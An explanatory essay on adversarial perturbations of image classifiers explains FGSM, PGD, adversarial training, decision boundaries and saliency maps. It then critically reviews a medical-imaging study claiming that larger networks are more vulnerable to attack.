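# Decision Boundary Plots and Saliency Maps as Explanations of How Network Size Affects Adversarial Vulnerability

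## Perturbations, decision boundaries, saliency maps and network size

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "whale" or "turtle" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "normal" for a chest X-ray. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long sequences of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. Researchers have studied a weakness in these networks since 2013. Someone who knows the weights can often change the label by altering every pixel by an amount too small to see. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, a well-known photograph classifier, with changes no larger than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

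Some networks lose far more accuracy than others under adversarial attack, and their accuracy on unaltered images doesn't predict which ones will. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, trained a five-layer network and a fifty-layer one on the same chest X-rays. The five-layer network's accuracy fell from 96.43% on clean images to 88.37% under attack, while the fifty-layer network's fell from 96.90% to 0.83%. To explain the difference, Rodriguez and colleagues used decision boundary plots, which show where the predicted class changes, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output. Whether these pictures can explain it depends on what exactly each of them shows.

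### Scores and decision boundaries

A greyscale picture of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 50,176 dimensions. For each point x, the network computes a score for each class i, called the logit fᵢ(x), and predicts the class with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

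For two classes i and j, what matters is the difference

F(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x).

F is positive where class i scores higher than class j, and negative where j scores higher. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between the two classes as the set of inputs with F(x) = 0. When there are more than two classes, some of that set has no effect on the label, because a third class scores higher there than either. The decision boundary that matters for the label is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal. In the X-ray example this boundary has 50,175 dimensions, so any drawing of it on a page leaves out nearly all of it.

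The boundary distance of an image is the length of the smallest change that moves it across the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as this distance. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, depends only on which side of the boundary each image lies on. Two networks can therefore agree on every test image and still have boundaries at very different distances from those images.

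### Two attacks and a defence

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 of the pixel range. Papers give ε on either a 0–255 scale or a 0–1 scale, so the same budget may be written as 8 or as 8/255, about 0.031. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST budget is much larger, because 0.3 on the 0–1 scale is about 76 steps out of 255.

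The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes its change in one step. Training has already supplied a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with weights θ gives the true class y of image x a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attack keeps only the signs in this list and moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

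x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such small changes add up using a linear score, w·x, the sum of all pixels each multiplied by its own weight. If the weights have average size m and there are n pixels, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, because every pixel's change moves the score in the same direction. For n = 50,176, m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 1.97, enough to overturn many classifications. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with equal-sized weights they typically shift the score by only about 0.009. The attack's shift is larger by a factor of √n, here 224, which grows with the number of pixels.

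Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that real networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Later evidence counts against this. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, and such a network is linear within each of many small regions and bends where they meet. If the linear explanation held, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different ones, and that the network bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can still succeed even if the linear explanation is wrong, because the gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction.

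Where the network bends, though, one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 in their CIFAR-10 training, with ε = 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale.

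Measured robustness depends on the attack used. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the same limit on perturbation size, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack. When measured with an actual attack, it is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, because a stronger attack may find a perturbation that the first one missed. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attack can do, though they grant that rare, isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

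The defence uses the same machinery. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images for the outer minimum. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM instead of PGD and trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. It cut the error of one type of digit classifier on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of ±ε left that error at 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbations mattered far more than their size. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks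 trained with FGSM fitted the narrow set of FGSM images and had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD did produce resistance, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images after PGD training, compared with 95.2% after standard training.

### The saliency map

The simplest saliency map is also a gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of one class's logit with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. They take absolute values and, for colour images, keep the largest of each pixel's three values. The resulting map is the same size as the original image and is brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the logit most.

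The idea of a saliency map comes from linear scores, w·x + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters in every image. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so Simonyan and colleagues approximate it near one image with a linear function and display that function's weights. They expected the bright pixels to fall on the object in the picture, but this is a hypothesis about trained networks and not part of the definition, which concerns very small changes to one image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the same definition and notes that raw maps tend to be noisy, which is one reason other methods average or smooth the gradient.

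### How attack, map and boundary are related

With two classes, the usual training loss for an image of class i is log(1 + e^(−F)), and its gradient is −∇F multiplied by a positive number. FGSM uses only the signs of this gradient, so it moves every pixel by ε against the sign of ∇F. The gradient ∇F is also perpendicular to the decision boundary at every point on the boundary. The saliency map for class i shows the size of ∇fᵢ, one of the two terms in ∇F = ∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ.

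A saliency map for a single class can mislead because it shows only one part of the difference F. Suppose someone adds the same quantity to every logit, say 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel. The differences between the logits stay the same, and so do the predictions, the probabilities, the boundary and the effect of every attack. Yet each class's saliency map now has a bright spot in the top left corner. A map of F avoids this problem, and the calculations below use it.

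For a linear classifier the link between gradient and boundary is exact. Let F(x) = w·x + b. A change r alters F by w·r, and to reach the boundary this has to cancel F. The shortest r that does so points straight along w, and its length is

|F(x)| / ‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂, the ordinary length of the gradient, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the attacker's limit is on the largest change to any coordinate, the best plan is to move every coordinate by the same amount, and the distance becomes |F(x)| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive both formulas.

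In a two-pixel example, the sign of F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 determines a picture's label. At the point (3, 2), F = 9 + 8 − 5 = 12. The gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 12/5 = 2.4, and the nearest boundary point is (1.56, 0.08). Measured by the largest change to either pixel, the distance is 12/(3 + 4), or about 1.71. FGSM with ε = 1.5 lowers F by 10.5 to 1.5, so the label stays the same, but ε = 1.8 lowers F by 12.6 and changes the label.

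Doubling all the numbers in the classifier, including the constant, gives F(x) = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10. At (3, 2), F is 24 and the gradient has length 10. The saliency map is twice as strong, but the distance to the boundary is still 24/10 = 2.4. Doubling the weights and constants of a deep network's last layer has the same effect. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, point out more generally that multiplying a classifier's output by a positive constant does not move its boundary. So a stronger saliency map does not by itself mean a more vulnerable network; the gradient has to be compared with the size of F.

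The pattern of the map affects the largest-coordinate distance to the boundary. If F stays at 12 and the gradient's length at 5, but the whole gradient falls on one pixel, as (5, 0), the ordinary distance is still 2.4, while the largest-coordinate distance rises from 1.71 to 2.4. The effect is much stronger with more pixels. A gradient of length 5 has ‖w‖₁ = 5 if it falls on a single pixel and ‖w‖₁ = 1,120 if it is spread evenly over 50,176 pixels, which puts the boundary 224 times closer for an attacker who may change every pixel a little. A network with a scattered map can therefore be more vulnerable to FGSM and PGD than one with a concentrated map, provided F and the gradient's length are the same for both and both networks are close to linear over the distance in question.

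The linear formula often gives the wrong distance to the decision boundary. In a one-pixel ReLU network with F(x) = 4 − x − 5·max(0, x − 1), the gradient at x = 0 has size 1, so the formula gives a distance of 4. But the function falls six times as fast past x = 1, which puts the boundary at x = 1.5. For F(x) = 4 − 4x + 4·max(0, x − 0.5), the formula gives a distance of 1, but there is no boundary because F levels off at 2. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) describe the same failure in image classifiers in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of a boundary segment, in a place where the real boundary does not run.

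DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, handles bends in the boundary by applying the linear formula at the image, moving to the estimated boundary, recomputing the gradient there, and repeating until the label changes. With several classes, it computes |F|/‖∇F‖₂ for each rival class and moves toward the one with the smallest value, which need not be the class with the second-highest score. For example, a rival 6 points behind with a gradient of length 6 is at distance 1, closer than a rival 2 points behind with a gradient of length 1, which is at distance 2. The method is greedy and can miss the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it too gives an upper limit on that perturbation's size.

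The DeepFool results show that the choice of method can change which of two networks appears more robust. DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 0.27% of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, two classifiers of photographs, so CaffeNet is the more robust. FGSM gave estimates of 3.5% and 4.7%, which are far too large and reverse the order.

### What "larger" can mean

Network size can mean at least three things: depth, which is the number of layers; width, which is the number of units per layer, or filters per layer in an image network; and the number of weights, which depends on depth, width and filter size. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 16 input and 16 output channels has 2,304 weights, and one with 160 of each has 230,400. Enlarging the filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raises the number of weights per pair of input and output channels from nine to 49.

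Ranking networks by depth can give a very different order from ranking them by number of weights. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) designed CBR-LargeT, the five-layer network in the chest X-ray comparison. Their paper, *Transfusion*, reports 8,532,480 weights for it and 23,570,408 for ResNet-50 as built for photographs, so the deeper network also has more weights. But He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who introduced the ResNet family in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, also built versions for CIFAR-10. Two of these, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, have about 0.27 and 0.46 million weights, so the five-layer CBR-LargeT has about thirty times as many weights as the twenty-layer ResNet-20. Anyone claiming that smaller networks are safer therefore has to specify whether "smaller" means fewer layers, narrower layers or fewer weights.

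Boundary complexity is a separate property that describes how curved, broken up or many-pieced the decision boundary is. Piwek and colleagues measure it by counting the straight pieces in the boundary of a ReLU network. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units and one output on points arranged in a spiral. The boundary had an average of 377 pieces after standard training and 259 after adversarial training, although the number of weights was the same. They note that this count ignores how long the pieces are and how they fit together, and their method is too slow for networks of practical size.

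More weights can also go with a simpler boundary, as two networks small enough to write out demonstrate. Both have two inputs and one hidden layer. The narrow network has two ReLU units and computes

F(x) = 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂).

Its boundary has three pieces: a vertical ray at x₁ = 1, a slanting segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a horizontal ray at x₂ = 1. The wide network has four ReLU units and computes

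F(x) = 1 − max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂).

Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, this equals 1 − x₁ − x₂, and the boundary is one straight line. The wide network has twelve weights and the narrow network has six, counting weights equal to zero but not the constants.

| Point | Narrow network: F | Narrow network: boundary distance | Wide network: F | Wide network: boundary distance |
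|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (−3, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 2.83 |
| (3, 0) | −2 | 2.00 | −2 | 1.41 |

The two networks classify each of the three points the same way. Compared with the straight boundary, the three-piece boundary is equally close to the first point, closer to the second and farther from the third.

### The explanation as a chain

Rodriguez and colleagues explain the vulnerability of large networks in medical imaging by a sequence of steps:

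larger network → more complex boundary → images nearer to the boundary → less robust network

Attack experiments on networks of several sizes can test whether size and adversarial vulnerability are correlated. Decision boundary plots and saliency maps are used to explain how size might affect vulnerability. That explanation needs separate evidence that size changes the decision boundaries or saliency maps, and that those changes affect vulnerability.

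The claim that larger networks have more complex decision boundaries is a claim about what training produces. A larger network can represent more complex boundaries, but it doesn't have to. He et al. note that a shallow network can be copied into a deeper one whose added layers pass their input through unchanged. The deeper network then has more weights but the same boundary. Training also doesn't reliably use the extra capacity. When He et al. trained plain networks, which lack the shortcuts that define a ResNet, the 34-layer network had a higher error on the training images than the 18-layer one, although it could in principle have represented the same function.

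The small example shows that a boundary with more pieces can be nearer or farther, so greater complexity does not always bring the boundary nearer. It may still tend to do so in trained networks. In the spiral experiment of Piwek and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the number of pieces, and a robustness score based on random noise rose from 94.3% to 98.9%. This fits the chain from network size to vulnerability, but the data had only two dimensions, the test used random noise rather than attacks, and the experiment varied the training method, not the network size.

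Mądry and colleagues argue the opposite. In their example, a straight line can separate the points of two classes, and a square around each point contains every perturbation within the budget. The line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that goes around all of them has to bend. They conclude that robustness requires a more complicated boundary, and therefore a network large enough to represent it. Both views can be right, in different cases, because a boundary may have bends that the data do not require, or lack bends needed to go around the squares. Experiments are needed to tell which is true of a given trained network.

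The last arrow, from nearness to lack of robustness, is nearly a definition. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, the true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that lie farther than ε from the boundary. A network with a large average distance can still have many images just within ε of the boundary, so the whole distribution of distances matters. This relation holds only for distances in the space of images, where the attacker works. Distances in a plot of the network's internal features, or in a two-dimensional projection of them, are different quantities, and their connection with robust accuracy needs separate evidence.

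## A medical-imaging study that used both kinds of picture

Before 2022, researchers had already suggested that medical-image classifiers are easy to attack because the networks are far larger than their simple tasks require. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked five networks, and the one they considered least complex withstood the attacks best by a wide margin. However, their boundary plots and saliency maps explain this result poorly, and that network probably did not have the fewest weights.

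### Data, networks and attacks

The study used three public data sets. The first has 5,863 greyscale chest X-rays, classed as pneumonia or normal. The second has about 17,800 colour dermoscopy images (magnified pictures of skin lesions), classed as melanoma or not melanoma. The third has 84,495 greyscale cross-sectional scans of the retina, made with light waves, in four classes: normal, abnormal blood vessels, deposits known as drusen, and swelling caused by diabetes.

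Rodriguez and colleagues trained the five-layer CBR-LargeT and ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on each data set. All the networks started from random weights and took images of 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers shuffled and split each data set ten times and trained every network once on each split, giving 50 trained networks per data set.

They then attacked each network with full knowledge of its weights, using about 150 test images from each class. They ran FGSM and a 20-step version of PGD with steps of a tenth of the budget. Twenty such steps can carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Both attacks had a target. Instead of raising the loss for the true class, they lowered the loss for the class y_LL that the network considered least likely. The one-step version is

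x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

This choice of target can inflate the accuracies under attack. With two classes, the least likely class is the one the network did not choose, so if the network has already misclassified an image, the attack pushes it toward the right answer. Each image corrected this way raises the accuracy under attack even though the network is no more robust. The inflation cannot exceed the share of clean images that the network got wrong, which was under 5% after standard training. With the four retinal classes, the least likely class is often not the nearest one, and an attack aimed at a nearer class might succeed with a smaller change. The retinal figures therefore probably overstate the robustness of all five networks.

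### Accuracy after standard training

The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD for three of the five networks. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with its standard deviation.

| Data set | ε | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 88.37 ± 2.31 | 15.07 ± 9.95 | 0.83 ± 1.23 |
| Dermoscopy | 0.1 | 92.63 ± 1.66 | 53.30 ± 10.61 | 43.63 ± 14.91 |
| Retina | 2 | 78.35 ± 10.70 | 55.85 ± 8.60 | 36.13 ± 11.56 |

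CBR-LargeT was the most robust network on all three data sets, by 73 points over ResNet-8 on X-rays and by 22.5 points on retinal scans. Its reported clean accuracy was within 1.5 points of every ResNet's. Chance variation between runs could not plausibly explain gaps this large in robustness.

Depth has a weaker effect among the ResNets. ResNet-8 beat ResNet-50 on all three data sets, but on dermoscopy the difference was 9.7 points with a standard error of about 5.8, so ten runs are not enough to establish a difference there. (That standard error is probably too low, because it treats the runs as independent even though the splits reuse the same images.) There is no consistent trend beyond 20 layers, and ResNet-20 scored 38.17% on dermoscopy and 35.23% on retinal scans, worse than ResNet-50 on both. The order on retinal scans also depends on the attack, since ResNet-50 scored 68.65% under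 FGSM and ResNet-8 scored 63.85%.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried budgets from 0.01 to 10. For each comparison, their table shows the results at the budget where the most and least robust networks were farthest apart.

On retinal scans, CBR-LargeT fell from 88.58% under FGSM to 78.35% under PGD, but on the other two data sets it lost almost nothing under the stronger attack. On X-rays it scored 88.83% under FGSM and 88.37% under PGD, while ResNet-8 fell from 24.63% to 15.07%. One possible reason is that CBR-LargeT's outputs change almost linearly within such small perturbations, so FGSM's single step works as well as PGD's twenty. Another is that its gradients are unreliable, which made both attacks less effective. Testing an attack that does not use gradients could distinguish between these explanations, but the study did not include one.

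The unit of ε is unclear. The researchers scaled their images to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale ε = 1 would let an attacker turn any image into any other, so no classifier could keep 88% accuracy. The first author's dissertation, *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks* (Rodriguez, 2023), extends the study and reports accuracies under PGD of up to 98% on MNIST digits at ε = 10. Both results make sense if ε counts steps of 1/255. The dermoscopy budget of 0.1 would then be a tenth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. An attacker who had to submit the 224 × 224 picture as an ordinary image file could not make so small a change, but one who could alter the numbers inside the program could.

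The paper appears to contain a copying error in the clean accuracies. It lists 95.53%, 95.03%, 95.07% and 95.20% for the four ResNets on dermoscopy, and the same four figures on retinal scans, though with different standard deviations. Rodriguez repeats them in the dissertation. If one set is wrong, nobody can check for that data set the claim that the networks were equally accurate before the attack. The dissertation also labels the dermoscopy table ε = 0.2, although the accuracies match the paper's and the dissertation's pictures use 0.1. A few other figures differ slightly between the two texts, such as 0.60% instead of 0.83% for ResNet-50 on X-rays. None of these discrepancies changes the order of the networks.

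### The boundary plots

To draw a boundary plot, Rodriguez and colleagues first recorded the output of a late layer of the network for every image, including the attacked ones. They reduced these outputs to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but does not in general preserve distances. They then fitted a k-nearest-neighbour classifier to the resulting points. This second classifier gives each location in the plot the most common label among the closest points, and that label determines the location's colour. According to Rodriguez, the labels used for the fitting were the network's own predictions.

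The border in the plot is therefore the border of the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. The network never classified the locations between the points, and most of them correspond to no known image. The outputs came from the last fully connected layer according to the paper, but from the layer before the classification layer according to the dissertation. If the paper's description refers to the final layer, t-SNE had hardly anything to reduce, because a two-class network gives only two numbers per image there.

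Rodriguez and colleagues judged ResNet-50's boundary to be more complex than CBR-LargeT's, and saw that points were crowded along ResNet-50's boundary but sparse along CBR-LargeT's. They based the middle steps of their chain on these two observations, which they made by eye, and reported no measurements of complexity or closeness. They grant that reducing the dimensions loses information, so the plots cannot fully capture a complex boundary. They maintain that the plots still give insight into why the networks are so sensitive.

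The X-ray plots are a good test of that because the attack had its largest effect on the X-rays. It cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.90% to 0.83%, so the predicted label changed for almost every attacked X-ray. If a plot placed images correctly relative to the network's boundary, almost every attacked point would cross it. But Rodriguez describes very little movement for either network, with ResNet-50's points going only slightly into the opposing region.

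The dissertation is also inconsistent about the clustering. In one passage Rodriguez writes that at larger perturbations the points of complex networks cluster less closely than those of simple ones, and in another that ResNet-50's points usually cluster much more closely. In the first passage he also explains vulnerability differently, writing that a more complex network gives the attacker a larger space to search for a good perturbation. But the attacker searches the images within ε of the original, and that set is the same for every network. Networks can differ in how much of the set they misclassify.

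### The saliency maps

Rodriguez and colleagues compared saliency maps for CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 before and after a PGD attack. They found that CBR-LargeT's maps concentrated on the medically relevant parts of the image, while ResNet-50's were scattered over areas unrelated to the disease. They explained this with a distinction from earlier research between robust features, which correlate strongly with the true class, and non-robust features, which correlate weakly. A network that relies on many non-robust features can be accurate on clean images, but a small perturbation can change many of those features at once. On this view, CBR-LargeT's maps focus on the relevant areas because it learned more of the robust features.

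They also compared each map with the one made after the attack. CBR-LargeT's maps hardly changed, which they took as a sign of robustness. Some of ResNet-50's maps also hardly changed, which they explained by arguing that small changes to non-robust features can greatly alter the output. If both the robust network and the vulnerable one are expected to produce stable maps, stability is not evidence of which network is robust. The comparison also has a technical problem, because each map shows the score of the class that the network predicted. When an attack succeeds, the maps before and after it therefore describe different classes.

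Rodriguez publishes only one image per network for each data set, and the predictions printed beside the maps make these examples harder to interpret. ResNet-50's X-ray shows pneumonia, but the network classified it as normal with 90.1% confidence before the attack and as pneumonia with 100% confidence afterwards. The attack corrected the mistake because it targeted the less likely of the two classes, which here was the right one. The map made before the attack therefore comes from an image that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and its scatter may have more to do with that error than with adversarial vulnerability. In the retinal example, the attack changed the predictions of both the small network and ResNet-50 from the correct diagnosis to "normal" with 100% confidence.

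Even if the difference in focus holds across many images, it would not show that the scatter causes the vulnerability, or that the bright pixels are the ones the network relies on. Each claim needs its own tests.

### The same pictures after adversarial training

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the four ResNets adversarially, but not CBR-LargeT, which gives a second set of networks for testing their interpretation of the pictures. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under PGD.

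| Data set | ε in the test | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 94.01 / 82.14 | 88.27 / 74.05 | 84.92 / 72.96 | 89.90 / 61.11 |
| Dermoscopy | 1 | 88.14 / 82.37 | 89.56 / 74.49 | 88.02 / 80.01 | 89.64 / 74.92 |
| Retina | 4 | 78.12 / 47.28 | 71.01 / 62.56 | 62.77 / 57.06 | 88.67 / 67.95 |

Adversarial training made the networks far more robust. At these budgets, they were more accurate than the same ResNets after standard training by more than 60 points on X-rays, 73 points on dermoscopy and 46 points on retinal scans. Yet Rodriguez and colleagues note that the boundaries in the plots became more complicated on all three data sets. If a complicated boundary in the plot meant a vulnerable network, they should have become simpler. Restricting the rule to networks trained in the same way would preserve the comparison between CBR-LargeT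 and ResNet-50, but it would mean giving up the general claim that complexity brings images closer to the boundary, since complexity and robustness rose together here.

The claim about closeness is better supported. In the new plots, Rodriguez and colleagues again associate vulnerability with points near the border, and they single out ResNet-8 on retinal scans and ResNet-50 on the other two data sets, which are the less robust networks in each case. But they already knew the attack results when they looked at the plots. A measured distance, or a judgement by someone who did not know which network was which, would be stronger evidence.

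After adversarial training, the network with the more focused saliency maps was less robust on two of the three data sets. Rodriguez and colleagues report that ResNet-50's maps were concentrated on the relevant regions, while ResNet-8's were scattered. Yet ResNet-8 was more robust on X-rays (82.14% against 61.11%) and dermoscopy (82.37% against 74.92%). ResNet-50 was more robust only on retinal scans (67.95% against 47.28%).

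The dermoscopy result is less secure than it looks because the attack can correct a network's mistakes. ResNet-8 misclassified 11.86% of clean dermoscopy images. If the attack corrected all of these, ResNet-8 classified only 70.51% of the images correctly both before and after the attack, while ResNet-50 could have done so for up to 74.92%. On X-rays, the same calculation gives at least 76.15% for ResNet-8 and at most 61.11% for ResNet-50, so ResNet-8 still ranks higher, provided the clean and attacked figures come from the same images.

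There are other reasons for caution about these results. The paper gives no standard deviations for them, so the variation between runs is unknown. The attack used in training was also weak. It took seven steps for X-rays and five for the other two data sets, each a tenth of the budget, so it could move a pixel from its starting point by at most 70% or 50% of the budget. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 added up to 175% of their budget.

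The training and test perturbation budgets matched only for dermoscopy. In units of 1/255, the researchers trained the networks with budgets of 3 on X-rays, 1 on dermoscopy images and 10 on retinal scans, then tested them with 10, 1 and 4 respectively. ResNet-8 still scored 82.14% on X-rays at more than three times its training budget, a surprising result that the researchers do not explain. According to the contribution statement, Rodriguez did the standard training and Nayak separately did the adversarial training, which may be why ε is written as 1 in one half of the study and as 3/255 in the other.

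Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the table that the adversarially trained network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust, or the least complex one if clean accuracies are similar. This rule is correct about the most robust network on all three data sets, but they made it to fit those data sets, and it does not predict how the other networks rank. ResNet-50 on X-rays and ResNet-8 on retinal scans each had the second-highest clean accuracy but were the least robust.

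### The same experiment on photographs and digits

Medical data sets often have only a few classes. To find out whether that produced the results, Rodriguez repeated the standard-training experiments on versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST with two, four and ten classes, using a six-layer network in place of CBR-LargeT.

On two-class CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at ε = 2 fell steadily with depth, from 87.30% for the six-layer network through 71.13%, 62.99% and 57.73% to 52.90% for ResNet-50. Accuracy on clean images was between 98.5% and 99.2% for every network. This is the study's clearest trend with depth, and it includes the ResNets.

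The ten-class results look similar under PGD, with the six-layer network scoring 84.03% at ε = 1 and ResNet-50 scoring 65.69%. But FGSM brought the six-layer network down to 76.43% and ResNet-8 from 89.56% to 66.10%, ten points lower than PGD did. PGD's twenty steps should do at least as much damage as FGSM's one, so these PGD figures are well above the worst case, perhaps because the least likely of ten classes is a poor target. Each attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the lower of a network's two results is the fairer figure. By that measure the six-layer network still leads, with 76.43%, but the four ResNets all fall between 65.69% and 68.41%, and the trend with depth disappears.

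Small networks had no clear advantage on MNIST. With ten classes and ε = 10, ResNet-8 was the least robust under PGD, at 89.77%, and ResNet-50 was the most robust, at 97.39%. ResNet-8 was also the least robust with two classes. The six-layer network stood out only with four classes, where it scored 93.25% and no ResNet exceeded 65.92%.

The CIFAR-10 saliency maps weaken the explanation offered for the medical ones. On clean images, the maps for the six-layer network and ResNet-50 highlighted much the same regions, although the networks' accuracies under attack differed by 34 points in the two-class version. ResNet-50 can evidently be much more vulnerable without relying on the wrong part of the image. Rodriguez suggests that the biological textures in medical images may account for the difference and leaves the question to further research.

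### What "least complex" means here

Rodriguez and colleagues call CBR-LargeT the least complex of their networks. It has the fewest layers, but the number of weights gives a different picture. Its five layers have 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, all of 7 × 7, so for colour images the convolution weights come to

49 × (3×32 + 32×64 + 64×128 + 128×256 + 256×512) = 8,534,624.

Three quarters of these are in the last of the five layers. The total is almost the same as the 8,532,480 that Raghu and colleagues reported for the network they designed.

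The number of weights in the ResNets depends on which kind the study used. The small ResNets that He and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 have 6n + 2 layers, which fits the depths 8, 20, 32 and 50 (n = 1, 3, 5 and 8). They have three stages of 3 × 3 filters, with 16, 32 and 64 filters per layer, and even the 50-layer version has only about 750,000 convolution weights. If the study used this kind, CBR-LargeT was by far the largest of the five networks.

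The dissertation suggests otherwise. Rodriguez describes starting with a standard network for photographs, the ResNet-50 in the Keras software library, and removing layers to get the other three. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three layers each, plus one layer at either end. The depths of the shallower versions also fit this pattern, with 2, 6 and 10 blocks. ResNet-50 would then have about 23.6 million weights. The size of the others would depend on which blocks remained, because a typical block in the last stage has 64 times as many weights as one in the first.

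| Network | Convolution weights if the ResNets are the small kind | Convolution weights if cut down from the photograph network | X-ray accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 8.5 million | 88.37 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.07 million | at most 8.0 million | 15.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | depends on the blocks kept | 7.10 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | depends on the blocks kept | 0.43 |
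| ResNet-50 | 0.75 million | about 23.6 million | 0.83 |

The upper limit for ResNet-8 assumes that both its remaining blocks are of the widest kind in the standard network. Neither the paper nor the dissertation gives weight counts or the arrangement of blocks, so confirming the layout would require the project's code. The paper gives a GitHub repository for its data. Whatever the layout, CBR-LargeT has more weights than ResNet-8 and was far more robust, so the largest gap in the study is not evidence that fewer weights make a network safer.

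It might still show that fewer layers do, but CBR-LargeT differs from the ResNets in other ways. It uses 7 × 7 filters throughout, while the ResNets rely mostly on smaller ones. After every convolution layer it applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and halves the width and height. Five rounds of this shrink a 224 × 224 image to about 7 × 7. It also has no skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block. Rodriguez reviews earlier work in which attacks that drew more on the gradients through skip connections transferred better to other networks. That work studied transfer between networks, not attacks by someone who knows the weights, but it makes skip connections a plausible cause of the difference.

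Isolating the effect of size would require varying only the width or depth of CBR-LargeT. The four ResNets come closer to this because they belong to one family, although removing blocks also removes skip connections. Their results support a modest advantage for the 8-layer version on X-rays and retinal scans, but no consistent trend among the three deeper versions.

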